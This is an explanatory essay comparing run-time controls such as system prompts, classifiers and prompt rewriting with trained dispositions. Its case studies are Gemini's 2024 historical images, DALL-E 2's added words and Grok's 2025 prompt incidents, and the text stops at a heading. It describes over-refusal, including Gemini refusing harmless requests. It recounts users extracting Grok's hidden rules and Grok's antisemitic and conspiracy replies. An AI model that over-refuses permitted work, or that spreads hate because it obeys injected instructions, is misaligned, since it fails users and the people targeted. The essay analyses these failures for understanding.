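# Prompts, filters and steering compared with training: how AI products fail out of context

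## Two ways to shape what an AI model does

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are assistants built around such models. A newly made model will continue almost any text in almost any manner, so its developer has to shape its behaviour, and can do so in two broad ways. The first is training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A *trained disposition* is a tendency that training has built into the weights and that appears without any added instruction. The second is to add *run-time controls* around the finished model while people use it, such as an inserted instruction or a filter on the answer, which leave the weights unchanged.

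Both training and the use of prompts, filters and steering have failed in public, sometimes absurdly, when a behaviour that made sense in one setting appeared in another. Developers and their critics disagree about which approach fails worse and which one's failures are easier to trace and repair. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the situation a control has access to when it acts, which depends on where it operates between a question and its answer.

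### The path of a request

A typical product puts a *system prompt* before the user's text. This contains the developer's instructions about tone, tools and forbidden subjects, and users usually don't see it. The product also adds earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps uploaded files or search results. Some products also rewrite the request. A classifier may then check the input before the model writes a response. A filter checks that response, and the user sees whatever passes.

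The model receives the system prompt and the conversation together, so it needs a way to rank conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order OpenAI uses: system messages from the model's provider come first, then instructions from the application's developer, then the user's, then text returned by tools such as a search engine. Taken in that order, each role's instructions narrow the set of possible answers. If a role's instructions would leave no possible answer, the model should ignore them. The model should therefore refuse a user who asks for a PIN that the system message marks as secret.

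A system prompt can change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a product that can add instructions to it, for example when an automated check flags a possible request for help with spam or malware.

*Prompt rewriting* changes or extends the user's request before the model receives it. It is most familiar from image generators. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft offered until March 2026. The user asks for a "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", and a language model turns those six words into more than eighty, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Microsoft's customers could read the new text afterwards but could not turn the rewriting off. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT also used rewriting to apply policy. It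 removed the names of public figures, gave the people in a picture specific attributes and made branded objects generic. The practice continued after DALL-E 3, and OpenAI still tells developers that its main model will revise their image prompts automatically. The rewriting step uses the request, but it follows instructions written before the request was made. The image model then receives a single finished description that doesn't show which words the user chose.

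A *safety classifier* checks whether a request or an answer falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the main model's response when they detect something potentially harmful. A classifier or other software acts as an *output filter* when it checks what the model has written and blocks, cuts or deletes it.

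Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, for example, filters both requests and answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four levels of severity. A request that crosses the set level returns an error. If an answer crosses it, an application that waits for the complete answer normally gets nothing, while one that displays the answer as the model writes it shows the user a reply that breaks off partway. If the filtering system is down, the request goes through unfiltered.

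A classifier may receive the user's latest message, the model's answer, or the whole chat. An answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful given the question that prompted it, and the reverse also happens. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company therefore replaced separate checks on input and output with a single classifier that receives both. But when a classifier checks more text, text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users. The checks on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web results.

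An AI product may send a flagged request to a different, less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called *fallback*. Fable 5 does this by default for many flagged requests, with a notice to the user and a label showing which model answered.

Another control works inside the model. As a model runs, it produces temporary internal numbers called activations, which it uses in the next step of its calculation. A developer can read these numbers for signs of a harmful request without changing the model's behaviour. *Activation steering* changes the numbers by adding a chosen pattern that pushes the output in a chosen direction. Unless the developer ties this push to a trigger, it acts the same way on every request, whether the question is about cookery or chemistry.

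### How training builds a disposition

Before anyone adds prompts, filters or steering, the developer makes the model in two stages. The first and longer stage is pre-training on text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the result as a map of the statistical distribution of human language, drawn from trillions of word fragments. The pre-trained model can continue a document, but it is not yet an assistant. The second stage, *post-training*, makes it one through examples and rewards.

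The developer first collects example requests with good answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The grader can be a short program if the task has a checkable result. For qualities such as tact, it is often a *reward model*, another AI system that has learned from people's rankings of answers.

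Nobody writes down the disposition that training produces. It consists of whatever raised the score, and the developer has to find out afterwards what that was. Guo and colleagues ran into this when they trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to respect the ranking of instructions. A model can score well on secret-keeping exercises by learning to refuse whenever a password appears, even if the request is harmless. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. So they added exercises in which a harmless request looked forbidden and a refusal counted as failure. In one, the higher-ranking instruction included a password and the statement that it was not confidential.

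The remedy worked on exercises of that type, where the score rose from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00. On an over-refusal test from another source, the score went from 0.91 to 0.90, so the improvement did not carry over to that test. The model's win rate in ordinary chat, measured against an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. These drops are small, and Guo and colleagues treat them as slight regressions, but the exercises were meant to teach the model which instruction outranks which, not to change its chat quality.

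Anthropic's staff suspect that such side effects can reach further. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document that Anthropic uses in training, gives the example of teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that does not serve the person. Along with the rule, the model might learn that it is the sort of entity that protects itself first, and carry that into conversations with no emotional content. Askell and colleagues offer this as their present understanding, and the example is hypothetical.

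### Three questions for a failure

An *out-of-context failure* is a behaviour meant for one kind of situation that appears where it plainly does not belong. Almost any bad answer looks senseless once someone has posted it online with a caption, so three questions help to judge whether a behaviour plainly does not belong.

A behaviour is out of context when it is irrelevant to the request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for its models, includes the case of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. An answer that begins by asking for an ethical justification breaks the rules. Tobacco does raise ethical questions, though, so the behaviour is overdone but not really misplaced. Asking for the same justification before writing a plan for a bakery would be out of context.

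One useful question about a failure is whether a person with the same information would have avoided it. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what the current interaction contains, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. A filter may have far less information than that, so the question is worth asking about two people, one who sees only the string the filter received and one who sees the whole conversation. If the first person would have made the same mistake, a better classifier will not help much, because the filter was given too little to judge by.

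Outsiders can sometimes tell which component produced a behaviour because some controls leave visible signs. Azure's filter attaches a code to an answer it has cut, image services return the rewritten prompt, and Fable 5 indicates when a fallback occurs. Training and system prompts leave no such signs. A refusal reads as ordinary sentences from the model whether it comes from training or a hidden instruction, and an outsider who cannot remove the instruction and try again can do little more than guess which was responsible. Official rules for a model's behaviour do not settle the question either. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and the product also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

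### Where the two kinds overlap

The division between run-time controls and trained dispositions is useful but not clean, because safety classifiers are themselves products of training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns to reproduce the labels people give to thousands of examples, which they mark as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it can infer the wrong thing, just as a chatbot can. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as text at run time, so a developer can edit it, but they can apply it only because OpenAI trained them to reason from policies. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, some with special training and some with only a prompt.

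System prompts depend on training even more directly. Learning to continue text does not in itself teach a model to treat the first paragraph as an order. Guo and colleagues came close to demonstrating this dependence. They gave GPT-5-Mini a safety policy in its system prompt before and after training it to rank instructions, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The improvement came from the change in the weights, although someone looking at the product might have credited the prompt.

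Developers also treat the two as alternative fixes for the same fault. When Anthropic's safeguards staff find a harmful pattern in Claude's answers, they can ask for a change to the reward model in training or to the system prompt of the model already in use. In mixed cases, a workable test is to remove an added component without changing the main model's weights. If the behaviour disappears, the component is part of the explanation for the failure, whatever training made it effective.

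### The dispute

Critics of run-time controls call them brittle because an instruction or threshold set in advance applies to every request, including ones its author never anticipated. They argue that a model with good judgment built in would at least consider the situation. Defenders reply that run-time controls are precise, and that engineers can read them and change them or switch them off in days. They consider training less precise because it also produces behaviour that nobody chose and that engineers can't simply delete.

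There is some measurement behind the charge of brittleness. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. They wanted to know whether a prompt makes a model better at telling the two sorts of request apart or merely readier to refuse. Signal detection theory, a method for separating skill from bias in yes-or-no judgments, gives each its own number. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, FA the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

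- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], where a lower value means a readier refusal

Prompts mostly changed how readily models refused (the criterion, c), with smaller and less consistent effects on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones (d′). Average c was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. A model with a d′ of 2.35, a middling value in these results, would refuse about 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the first criterion, and about 73% and 4% at the second. Clearer wording made models more willing to refuse but not reliably better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

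The choice of model affected d′ far more than the choice of prompt. This favours the view that judgment has to come from the model, but the models may differ in size and design as well as post-training. The three most advanced models were also each tested on only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study.

The defenders' best evidence is how quickly engineers can revise these controls. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also produced more *false positives*, harmless requests that a control treats as harmful, in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had accepted such errors from the start, setting the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably benign. In August, Anthropic redrew the boundary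 of its biology classifier so that it would trigger on many fewer harmless requests. Fast revisions can also introduce errors quickly, but engineers can correct them without waiting for a new main model.

Engineers can read only some run-time controls. A system prompt is text, and so is a policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard. A traditional classifier, however, is a set of weights, and changing its policy means retraining it. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform one that reasons from a written policy, so the readable control is sometimes less accurate.

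Training involves a similar trade-off. Askell and colleagues agree that clear rules are more transparent and predictable than judgment and make violations easier to spot, but they prefer judgment in most cases because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They are comparing two things to teach a model, and a rule taught in training can be as rigid as one in a prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

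## Google Gemini's historical images and the rewriting of image prompts

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app generated images of people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers, and within days Google stopped it from generating any images of people. Most outside commentators blamed prompt rewriting, so the episode is a useful test of the claim that run-time controls are brittle. Google's own explanation was less specific, and training may have caused part of the failure.

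### What users asked for and what they got

Google had added image generation to the Gemini app about three weeks earlier. The feature used a separate image model, Imagen 2, according to *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president's later explanation.

The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) described how a former Google employee asked for pictures of a Swedish woman, an American woman and so on, and posted the results, nearly all of which seemed to show people of colour. Other users, many of them on the political right, then tried historical subjects. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) described a viral post in which a request for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers produced four men in colonial dress, including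 a Native American in a headdress, a Black man and an Asian man. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) included an example in which a user asked for a "historically accurate" medieval British king and still got implausible ones.

Gemini's results were uneven. When The Verge asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922. But its request for "the Founding Fathers" returned almost only white men. A Washington Post reporter who asked for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man got white people each time. People had shared the worst pictures, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them.

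Gemini also refused some requests. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reported that it often thwarted requests for images of white people. By Wednesday 21 February it was refusing historical subjects too. On a desktop computer, The Verge could not get images of German soldiers from the Nazi period or an American president from the 1800s, though the mobile app still drew the soldiers with the same fault. Google may have added some of these late refusals during the uproar, so they are poor evidence about the product it launched.

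That Wednesday Google said Gemini was generally right to show a wide range of people but was "missing the mark here". On Thursday it paused Gemini's generation of images of people, and on Friday it published Raghavan's explanation. The following Tuesday its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

### How a rewritten prompt produces the wrong soldier

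Suppose a user asks for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943. In a product that rewrites prompts, a language model receives the request together with standing instructions about pictures. One of these tells it to vary the ethnicity and gender of the people shown. The language model follows the instruction and writes a fuller description, such as "an illustration of a South Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943, in a grey uniform and steel helmet". (This wording is invented. Google's explanation included none of Gemini's actual instructions.)

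The image model then draws what the description specifies. It learned from captioned pictures to produce images that match the text it receives, even when the text combines things that rarely or never appeared together in its training. People usually want this. Google's August 2024 announcement *New in Gemini*, for example, showed a ball gown made of paper napkins. An image model with this ability will also draw the South Asian woman in the German uniform if the description calls for her.

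Without the added words, the picture would probably have been accurate. An image model tends to reproduce what its training pictures most often show, and photographs of German soldiers from the 1940s overwhelmingly show white men. The added words counteracted this tendency even though, for this request, it matched history.

### DALL-E 2 and the sign

OpenAI had a similar but smaller episode in July 2022 with DALL-E 2, an earlier image model. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures of people better reflect the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

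Users discovered the words added to their prompts by leaving sentences unfinished. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. Some of the resulting pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" or "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022).

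The trick works because the product adds words to the end of the user's prompt. If the user's text stops at "says", the next word becomes the text on the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt, so a legible "BLACK" was good evidence that the word had been added. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, choosing them with weights based on the world's population.

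Zhang also asked for a stick figure in front of a text sign. DALL-E 2 drew a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". A stick figure has no visible race to diversify, so the added words were out of context 19 months before the German soldiers, although few people noticed. The case also supports the claim that run-time controls are easier to trace. People with no access to OpenAI's code or weights identified the added words by using an unfinished prompt, and a company spokesperson could describe the rule behind them.

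### The missing condition

OpenAI's rule added words only if the user had named no race or gender. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" names neither, so the same rule would have altered it. A safe rule also has to check whether anything else in the request determines who should appear.

| Request | Does it name race or gender? | Does anything else settle who appears? | Would a varied cast suit it? |
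|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter | No | No | Yes |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Race | No | In gender only |
| A German soldier in 1943 | No | The army and the date | No |
| The founders of a named company | No | They are real people | No |
| A street scene in Tokyo | No | The place, in part | In local proportions |

Raghavan acknowledged in his post that Google's tuning to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show ...". He wrote that Google wanted a range for requests such as someone walking a dog, but that requests for a specific type of person, such as a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular cultural or historical setting, should get an accurate answer.

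The request gave the date and the army, so a human illustrator with only the user's words would have avoided the worst pictures. Some filters fail because they receive too little text to judge by, but the rewriting step had the whole request. A language model able to write the description could very likely have answered a question about who served in the German army in 1943. Either the instructions did not call for that knowledge, or they were worded so strongly that the model followed them anyway. If the model followed instructions too readily, its training is partly at fault.

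Other requests are harder to settle than the one for a soldier. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered contenders for the role were Black men from African countries. It also mentioned archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Baum and Villasenor (2024) argue in *Rendering misrepresentation* that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik or Tokyo should reflect the mix of people who typically live there. A simple exception for history would not be enough for such requests, because accuracy depends on how often each group appears.

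Three companies made this mistake. Baum and Villasenor note that users criticised Meta's image tool, Imagine, for depicting the Founding Fathers as racially varied. Ars Technica had noticed signs in December 2023 that the tool was adding diversity terms to prompts. A weakness in the method therefore seems a more likely explanation than one careless sentence at Google.

Such a rule can also fail to apply where it should. Baum and Villasenor tested OpenAI's later model, DALL-E 3, in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with "a diverse group", but when they asked for "rich people", it typically didn't mention diversity, and the pictures showed little. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the change, though they have nothing to do with whether diversity suits the request.

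### The problem the added words were meant to solve

Developers added these words to correct a fault in image models, which learn from captioned pictures, mostly from American and European websites, and reproduce the most common associations in them. Early DALL-E 2 users complained that the prompt "CEO" usually produced a white man and that "angry man" produced Black men. The Washington Post had found that Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, produced only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients were white in US census data.

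Adding words to a prompt takes much less work than fixing the problem in training. The Washington Post described such system-level rules as a typical response to bad publicity, less onerous than filtering billions of pictures and captions or adjusting the model with human feedback. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, argued in the same article that companies should fix the data instead. Offert and Phan put the objection more sharply, writing that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user."

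Another of Baum and Villasenor's tests supports this point. They asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be young, white and male. The rewritten prompts had added a tailored suit and a city office but no race, gender or age, so the image model had supplied those itself. Because the rewritten text was available, Baum and Villasenor could trace each stereotype to the component that produced it, which would have been much harder with a single model that went straight from request to picture.

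Changing the training data also has side effects. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures before it trained DALL-E 2, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this created or amplified biases towards certain demographic groups. OpenAI tried to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one, but was still studying the difficult problem of bias in the original data. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied more on narrow ones. It did so partly because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model trained on the remaining pictures less likely to draw women. Users could not have discovered this effect by entering an unfinished sentence as a prompt, and it was not exposed by a viral picture.

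A company can also collect better pictures for training. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* cites Adobe, which paid photographers to shoot thousands of photos for its Firefly image generator. This is expensive, and the company still has to choose what mix of people to aim for. Better data would help an image model learn that firefighters vary and that wartime German soldiers mostly did not. But if training simply rewards a model for showing a range of people, it could produce the same inaccurate images of soldiers, because of its training rather than a rewritten prompt.

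### What Google said and what outsiders inferred

Raghavan's post said that Google had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people without accounting for exceptions. It also said that "over time, the model became way more cautious than we intended", refusing harmless prompts that it took to be sensitive. The post never used the phrase "prompt rewriting". Among engineers, "tuning" can mean either further training or adjusting a product's instructions until the results improve. NPR took it to mean fine-tuning, a form of training, whereas Ars Technica and Platformer attributed the pictures to changed prompts.

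Several pieces of evidence suggest that Google's product changed users' image prompts, but none is conclusive. OpenAI had used the method before. A user on X said that Gemini had described its own instructions, and Ars Technica found the description consistent with how system prompts work, though chatbots also make up such descriptions. Stronger evidence comes from a request, recorded by Know Your Meme, for an image of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini produced no image and offered a written description that included "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the visible request asked only for the company's founders and did not mention ethnicity or gender. The model probably received those details from another part of the product.

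Mitchell also suggested to The Washington Post that Google might have generated, say, ten pictures for each request, ranked them by skin tone and displayed the top four. That would also be a run-time control, but it could only select from pictures the image model had already generated, and it would not account for the Fairchild text. Adding words to users' prompts would explain more of what they saw, but the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cautioned that nobody outside Google knew for certain whether Gemini did this. Raghavan's post did not include Gemini's instructions, which would have settled the question, whereas xAI published those of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

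The refusals are harder to explain, because a model that "became" too cautious sounds like one trained to refuse too much, but a stricter instruction or filter could have had the same effect. Gemini's written answers had a similar fault. According to NPR, when asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it replied that this was difficult to say definitively. Rewriting image prompts cannot have caused that answer, which suggests a wider reluctance in the chat model. That reluctance could have come from training or from the model's general instructions, and Google did not specify which in its explanation. The wrong pictures are therefore reasonable evidence against a run-time control, but the refusals should not count against either training or run-time controls.

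### Pictures of people since the pause

Ars Technica suggested that Google could stop its system from inserting diversity terms into historical requests. If the fault lay in an instruction, that edit would have taken minutes. Pichai spoke of relaunching within weeks, but Google did not begin to restore images of people until the end of August 2024, six months after the pause. It did so with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users writing in English. Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and more adversarial testing. It still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors.

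The delay somewhat weakens the argument that run-time controls are quick to repair. Google could turn the feature off within days, but to turn it back on, the company had to show that the next version would handle thousands of requests nobody had yet tried. Adding a one-line exception was not enough for that. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff had probably lacked the time and resources to do it.

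Google's current image models, presented on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page, are built on Gemini itself, whereas the 2024 feature relied on a separate image model. A more capable model can account for more of a request's meaning, but a developer can still put instructions or filters around it. According to a reply in *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, generic prompts such as "beautiful woman" often produce a face that resembles a famous actor's, which sets off a safety filter against deepfakes. The reply recommends adding mixed ancestry to the prompt, for example half-Estonian and half-Peruvian.

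## Grok's system prompt changes in 2025

Google never released the instructions behind Gemini's pictures, so outsiders had to infer them. Outsiders have more information about Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's instructions caused three public scandals in 2025, and each time xAI confirmed that the instructions were involved and gave some account of what had happened.

People can use Grok as an ordinary chatbot, or they can tag its account in a discussion on X, Musk's social network, and get a public reply. The failures of May and July happened on X.

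### February: sources about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days users were posting answers that were awkward for the company. As The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) recounts, Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. When users asked who deserved the death penalty in the United States, it listed Trump first. xAI patched the death penalty answers with an added instruction not to comment on such cases, and said a permanent fix would follow once it had found the cause.

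On 23 February users found another instruction. According to eWeek, one user had asked Grok to print all the rules it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In a post reproduced by the Latin Times (2025), the line appears in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

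Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The company did not say when the line went live, but Grok 3 was less than a week old, so it was probably there for a few days at most.

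The instruction affected answers only when a search turned up sources of the kind it described, so its effects did not appear out of context. A question about baseball, for example, would have got the usual answer. Users found the bias by reading the instructions and might not have noticed it from the answers alone.

After the fix, Grok again told Nolan that Musk amplifies disinformation. In April, however, The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have trained the model further or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. If xAI did retrain Grok, the training produced much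 the same evasion as the February instruction but left no instruction in the prompt for users to find.

### 14 May: South Africa in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. That day Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on all sorts of subjects. The phrase refers to a far-right conspiracy theory that an organised campaign is killing white farmers there because of their race.

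404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* printed one of the replies in full. A baseball podcast had asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok put his wins above replacement, a measure of a player's value, at about 6.5. It continued with "Regarding the South African context" and several sentences about farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer".

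Grok gave a long response about South Africa to someone who asked about a picture of a dog. It did the same when people asked about proposed cuts to Medicaid and the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

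The exact wording of the instruction is uncertain. xAI confirmed only that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". A fuller version appeared in Grok's output, in an exchange that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared and Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reproduced. This version required Grok to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real", acknowledge that the issue was complex, and reflect this view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". Platformer warned that chatbots make such things up and that Grok deserved particular distrust.

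The alleged text explains why the subject kept coming up, but it fits the content of the replies less well. The baseball reply cited official data that treat farm attacks as part of broader crime, and it found no conclusive evidence of genocide. If the text is genuine, Grok followed the instruction to raise the subject more closely than the instruction to take a side. Its training may have made it less likely to assert the claim outright.

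Before xAI gave an explanation, 404 Media asked two researchers what had gone wrong. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected that someone had added text to the prompt, because the replies were so irrelevant. He reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but thought that a bad round of training could have taught Grok to apply a new pattern everywhere. He also raised the possibility that someone had deliberately steered the model's internal state. The irrelevant replies were therefore not enough to identify the cause, but the fault came and went within a day, which was easier to explain by a prompt than by training.

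xAI's statement, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes, came the following evening and blamed an "unauthorized modification". The company had restored the earlier prompt. It gave no end time, but reporters described the replies as lasting a few hours on the Wednesday, so the change was probably live for less than a day. xAI did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo pointed out that on the previous day Grok had contradicted a post Musk shared about crosses said to stand for murdered white farmers, but it had no proof that Musk was involved.

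On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that political motives might have shaped it. The Decoder suggested this could be a side effect of the May prompt, which reportedly also called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives". xAI had not confirmed a connection. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

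### Why the instruction reached baseball

A model receives its whole system prompt with every question, including instructions that are irrelevant to the question. So in May, Grok's input for the Henderson question contained an instruction about South Africa followed by a request for baseball statistics.

In most of the training examples that teach a model to follow its system prompt, the instructions are presumably relevant to the right answer. A model trained on these examples will tend to treat anything in the system prompt as relevant, and it has seen few examples where it should ignore an irrelevant instruction.

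The ranking of instructions helps to explain why the Henderson reply included both the baseball figure and a passage on South Africa. The figure alone would have satisfied the user, but it would not have followed the system prompt. The users' complaints had little effect because they came from a lower-ranking role and the instruction was present again for the next reply. Instructions can weaken over a long conversation, but exchanges with Grok on X are often only a post or two.

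Most system prompts contain instructions that are irrelevant to most questions, and usually nobody notices. For example, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot Sydney was instructed to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, according to 404 Media. That instruction was present even when someone asked about the weather, but a prohibition gives the model nothing to do until the forbidden thing comes up. Grok's February instruction to ignore certain sources worked the same way, as did OpenAI's later instruction against mentioning goblins.

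An order to include something is different, because a model can carry it out in any reply. Unless the prompt limits it, the order always applies. Whoever made the May change could have limited it with a few words such as "if the user asks about South Africa". If Tufekci's version is genuine, they instead extended it to unrelated questions.

How much blame the model deserves depends on how the instruction was worded. A press officer with a memo about South Africa would not bring it up when a caller asked about baseball, but an obedient one might if the memo said to do so even when the question was unrelated. If Grok's instruction said this, the absurd replies were mainly the fault of the person who wrote it. Otherwise, Grok's poor sense of what was relevant explains more of the problem.

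### July: old instructions and antisemitic posts

xAI changed Grok's instructions twice in the days before the July failure. The first change was public. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July the company added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By the morning of 8 July users were complaining of a shift to the right, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, attributed to the new instructions.

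The second change was not public at the time. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that handles posts before they reach the model. According to the company's later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), this update restored a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.

The next day Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes a thread in which Grok claimed, apparently wrongly, to identify a woman in a screenshot. It remarked of the surname Steinberg, "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what it meant, it said the name was Jewish and listed antisemitic stereotypes. Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with "this problem", meaning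 Jewish people, and Grok chose Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. To find the cause, its engineers ran what they called ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which removal makes the fault disappear. They blamed three instructions:

- one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
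- one to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the response
- one to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

xAI said that instructions in Grok's system prompt led it to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

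None of the three instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or any other subject. Like the May instruction, they applied to every reply, but in most threads they would have done little harm. A bot told to match the tone of a thread will make jokes when baseball fans are joking with each other, but it is also more likely to sound like neo-Nazis when they wrote the other posts.

Unlike the May replies, which ignored the discussion around them, many of the July replies followed it too closely. This made the July failure less absurd but much more harmful. It would also have been harder to prevent by adding a condition to the prompt. An author can easily write "only if the user asks about South Africa" but cannot list every thread in which matching the tone would be wrong, so Grok needed to recognise such threads itself and decline to join in.

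### Was the model at fault in July?

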